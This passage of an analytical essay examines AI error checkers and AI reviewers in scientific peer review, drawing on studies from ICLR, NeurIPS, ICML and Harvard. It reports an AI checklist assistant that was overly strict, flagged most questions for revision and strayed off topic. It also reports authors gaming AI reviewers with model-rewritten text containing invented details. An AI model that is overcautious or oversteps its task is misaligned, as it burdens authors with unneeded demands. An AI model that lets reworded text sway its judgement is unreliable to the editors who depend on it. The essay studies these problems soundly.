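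Gwet's AC1 is 0.75, which is fairly good agreement for a subjective question. The scientists in Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study reached a kappa of only about 0.44 on whether a criticism belonged in a review, though they rated a much wider range of criticisms.

The checker rated 76 mistakes as substantive and people rated 86, but they disagreed about some of them. The checker called 24 of the people's 86 minor, so an editor who read only the flags marked "substantive" would miss 28% of the serious mistakes on the list. People thought 14 of the checker's 76 were minor.

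The table also leaves out the 53 false alarms. If the checker marked these as substantive at the same rate as the real mistakes, it would add about 15 substantive flags, bringing the total to about 91. Only 62 (68%) would be both real and serious.

The human ratings aren't a firm standard either. Bianchi and colleagues report that their annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a mistake was substantive, so they advise caution about the exact number of substantive mistakes. They don't give a rate of disagreement, but two people would probably have disagreed about some of the 38 mistakes.

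One of the 38 comes from an ICLR 2022 paper on few-shot learning, which trains models on very few examples. The paper's derivation of the quantity its method maximises uses the integral of the logarithms where it should use the logarithm of an integral. The two are different, just as the base-10 logarithm of the average of 10 and 1,000 is 2.7, while the average of their logarithms is 2.

The checker found this mistake and rated it minor, while the human reviewer rated it substantive. Both ratings are defensible. The experimental results may stand, because a method can perform well even if its derivation is wrong. But the derivation was the paper's justification for the method, and without it the paper no longer explains why the method works. No calculation can settle whether the results or the explanation matters more.

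### From flags to a decision

A person should first check whether a flag is right and then rate the severity of the error, preferably before seeing the checker's rating. To rate it, they can ask what would have to change in the paper if the error were corrected. An error that invalidates a theorem is serious, while a wrong figure number isn't.

Bianchi and colleagues suggest that a "No immediate fix" response from the checker can itself indicate a severe problem, but this is a weak signal. In one case, a paper gave the number of optimisation steps as both 500 and 1,000. Only its authors could know which was right, so no outsider could safely correct the contradiction, yet both the checker and the human reviewer rated it minor.

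A conference should not accept or reject papers based on the number of flags, because the checker flagged something in 99.2% of papers that had already passed peer review. Counting only substantive flags doesn't solve the problem, since about 27% of the published papers had at least one.

Asking the model for a verdict is no safer. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 language technology conference. Four models accepted nearly all of them, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two thirds, while the conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. The prompts didn't specify an acceptance rate, so the models may simply have applied a low standard. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

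Small, checkable mistakes could also draw attention away from larger questions. Bianchi and colleagues hope instead that a checker will leave reviewers more time for novelty, significance and conceptual insight. They propose that the checker list possible errors and that reviewers judge whether the errors are real and how much they matter.

Automated flags save reviewers time only if verifying them takes less work than reviewers already put into finding errors, and many reviewers may put in very little. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. Verifying a list of five flags is extra work for a reviewer who would not have checked the proofs. The paper gets a better check, but the reviewer has less time for everything else.

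The burden on authors can be worse, because journals usually require them to answer every point, however small. The computational biologist Heng Li reports seeing an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a single paper (Li, 2026, *Is AI review better than human review?*).

None of these studies measured whether reviewers pay less attention to a paper's importance after reading a list of its errors. Still, some precautions take little effort. Reviewers can write down their view of the paper's contribution before they see any flags. Editors can pass minor flags to the authors without requiring a reply. Authors can also run the checker before they submit, as Bianchi and colleagues suggest, which would remove many small mistakes.

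### Whether people should keep the larger questions

Bianchi and colleagues see their checker as a complement to human reviewers. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, would separate the two roles more completely. People would read a short brief and judge whether the research is worth pursuing, while machines would verify a detailed appendix containing the experimental record. A paper would have to pass both tests. Kostakos accepts that "worthwhile" is a subjective standard but argues that reviewers already present their taste as a judgement of soundness, and that an explicit judgement is easier to contest.

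The automated part of this proposal needs a better checker than Bianchi and colleagues', which missed 40% of injected errors. Another problem is that someone who reads only the brief can't judge whether the experimental design suits the field.

Both proposals assume that people are better at the larger questions. King and Worthington (2026) challenge that assumption in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the quality of the reviews they received as high or very high.

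In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript in two ways. In the "matched" condition, it had the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had a purpose-built prompt and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged which review was better, both overall and in whichever of seven areas applied to the paper, such as theory and idea, methods, and sources. A review won only if GPT-5.5 picked it regardless of which review was shown first.

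The tuned AI review won 132 of 134 overall comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former journal editors judged ten pairs each and chose the AI review 26 times out of 30 (87%). King and Worthington report that, counting both the editors' and GPT-5.5's judgements, the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and in each of the seven areas.

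A separate audit checked the claims in the matched AI reviews and the human reviews against the manuscripts. It found that 57 of 1,039 claims in the AI reviews were incorrect (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 in the human reviews (15.9%). A review's claims include plain descriptions of the paper as well as criticisms, so these rates aren't comparable with the checker's precision. But they show that a model without an exclusion instruction can make fewer false statements than paid experts.

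Heng Li objects that a language model did most of the judging, and models may favour reviews written by other models. King and Worthington anticipated this problem and used a judge from a different company. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews also kept their advantage when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in an AI style or compared only reviews of similar length.

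Those checks deal with style and length, but models could also favour the same kinds of criticism. In Zhao and colleagues' study of literature reviews, two models from different developers agreed with each other far more often than one of them agreed with experts. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

Li also objects that the editors had not read the papers closely, and EconoTimes reports that they had not read them at all. Their preference is still unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for 26 out of 30 runs from about 70% to 95%. According to Turner, they also didn't know that one review in each pair came from a model, which rules out a simple prejudice for or against AI.

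But an editor who hasn't read the manuscript can tell only whether a review seems thorough and useful, not whether its criticisms are true or whether it has missed the paper's main problem. The audit provides evidence on whether the criticisms are true. In a later check, GPT-5.5 also received the manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs, but no human who had studied the papers compared the reviews. Li's objections therefore weaken the finding about importance more than the finding about correctness.

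Li points out that no study has tested AI reviews in a normal review cycle, with compulsory replies. King and Worthington acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the reviews improved the papers or helped editors decide what to publish. Li also concludes that authors and reviewers generally prefer human reviews, which is hard to reconcile with the AAAI pilot, where participants favoured the AI reviews on six of nine criteria.

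Other criticisms concern how far the result generalises. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) relays complaints that the sample contained little qualitative research and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. King and Worthington also want more evidence from outside rapidPeer and the social sciences.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that AI reviews are more alike than human reviews, a problem that comparing single reviews can't detect. They ran reviewing software from the Agents4Science conference on 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and measured how similar the reviews were in content and language, with 1 as the maximum. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers had a similarity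 of 0.646, compared with 0.470 for people. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers.

The difference was much smaller among the reviews that ICLR 2026 actually received. Reviews that a detector classified as fully AI-generated had a similarity of 0.486 across papers, compared with 0.467 for the rest.

Similar reviewers are a problem because their errors don't cancel out. If k reviewers' errors have the same variance and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging the reviewers' scores gives:

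variance of the average error = variance of one error × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

With four independent reviewers, a quarter of the variance remains. If ρ is 0.5, 62.5% remains with four reviewers, and adding more cannot bring it below 50%.

Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score was higher for the accepted paper about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about four fifths of the conference's reviews were at least partly human, so the human averages probably rested on more scores per paper. The conference had also used those scores to make its decisions.

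These findings don't contradict King and Worthington's, because one AI review could be better than one human review even though a second AI review adds much less than a second human one would. The lack of variety matters most for questions on which experts can reasonably disagree, such as a paper's importance. It matters less for checking a derivative, where four models that agree may all be right, although they may also all miss the same mistake.

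Baumann and colleagues accept that models may suit tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as finding invented references. For tools that detect errors in proofs or statistics, they want higher precision before the output influences reviewers, and they cite false-positive rates of up to 35%. In the validation sample, 17% of the checker's flags were false alarms, about half that rate, but Baumann and colleagues don't say what rate they would accept.

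Turner thinks an accountable person should decide whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal, because that means deciding what a field should read. King and Worthington's results can't settle this question, because even a model that judged importance well would not be accountable for its choices.

### Limiting the model's authority instead of its topics

Conferences have also limited what a model's output can affect, rather than the topics it may discuss. *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of several models that commented on the human reviews, not the papers, and encouraged reviewers to be more informative, clear and specific. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the comments, which played no part in acceptance decisions.

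The organisers tested the system in a randomised trial, assigning 22,467 reviews to a feedback group and 22,364 to a control group (Zou and Thakkar, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*). The system commented on 18,946 reviews, and 26.6% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, adopting 12,222 suggestions. In a blinded comparison, machine learning researchers judged that the feedback had improved the review in 89% of cases.

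The 89% figure shows that revised reviews were usually better than the originals, but most reviewers changed nothing. The randomised comparison measures the effect on the whole group. In that comparison, authors' replies were 48 words longer on average when the reviewer was in the feedback group, and acceptance rates didn't differ significantly.

Models gave useful advice here on clarity and helpfulness, which are subjective criteria. A bad suggestion did little harm because the reviewer could ignore it. Designers may therefore not need to exclude subjective topics if a person decides what to do with each comment.

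In 2024, NeurIPS gave GPT-4 a narrower task: checking authors' answers to the conference's 15-question checklist, one question at a time. Only the authors saw the results. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports 234 submissions to the assistant. About 70% of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using it found it useful. Inaccuracy was a complaint in 20 of the 52 survey responses that described problems, and excessive strictness in 14.

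The assistant distinguished between papers no better than a count of flags did. It advised every author to improve the answers to at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half of them to improve 12 or more. Goldberg and colleagues had asked the model to separate minor issues from critical ones, but merged the two levels before showing authors the results because they worried that the model's ratings would be too harsh.

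GPT-4 also went beyond the questions. It agreed that the question about proofs didn't apply to one paper, which had no theoretical results, but then advised the authors to explain the assumptions behind their statistical models. When it assessed answers to the ethics question, it sometimes raised reproducibility. Asking a specific question evidently doesn't ensure that the response stays on topic, at least with a 2024 model.

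A narrow task doesn't prevent manipulation either. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors could make the assistant more lenient by having a model rewrite their justifications, even with invented details. Baumann and colleagues saw a similar effect on full reviews, where having a model rewrite a paper without new experiments raised its AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. In one case, the rewrite cost about $0.25. A checker that gives no score removes the incentive to raise it, but authors could still try to reword a flawed passage until the checker stops flagging it.

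ICML, another machine learning conference, restricted how its human reviewers used language models instead. In 2026, it randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned the models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their own text but not to judge the work. Kim, Deng and colleagues found almost no difference in scores or decisions between the policies. However, 22.5% of survey respondents under the ban reported using a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the other policy reported at least one forbidden use. This rule-breaking makes the groups more alike, so the true effect of using a model could be larger. Even if a conference controls the prompt in its own checker, it can't stop reviewers from asking another model for an opinion on the whole paper.

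Two of the checker's developers, Bianchi and James Zou, also worked on Agents4Science, a conference where three models scored whole papers. The web page *Research Analysis* describes three AI reviewers whose average scores match those from the conference. It found that the highest and lowest scores for a paper were at least three points apart, on a six-point scale, for 49% of papers.

Baumann and colleagues tested the same software on ICLR papers and found a different pattern. GPT, which had been the harshest of the three reviewers at Agents4Science, gave an average score of 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.1 from Claude and 4.3 from human reviewers. The correlation between AI and human scores was only 0.15. The two tests used different papers, scales and model versions, so a designer who wants scores from a model would have to recalibrate them for each venue and each new model.
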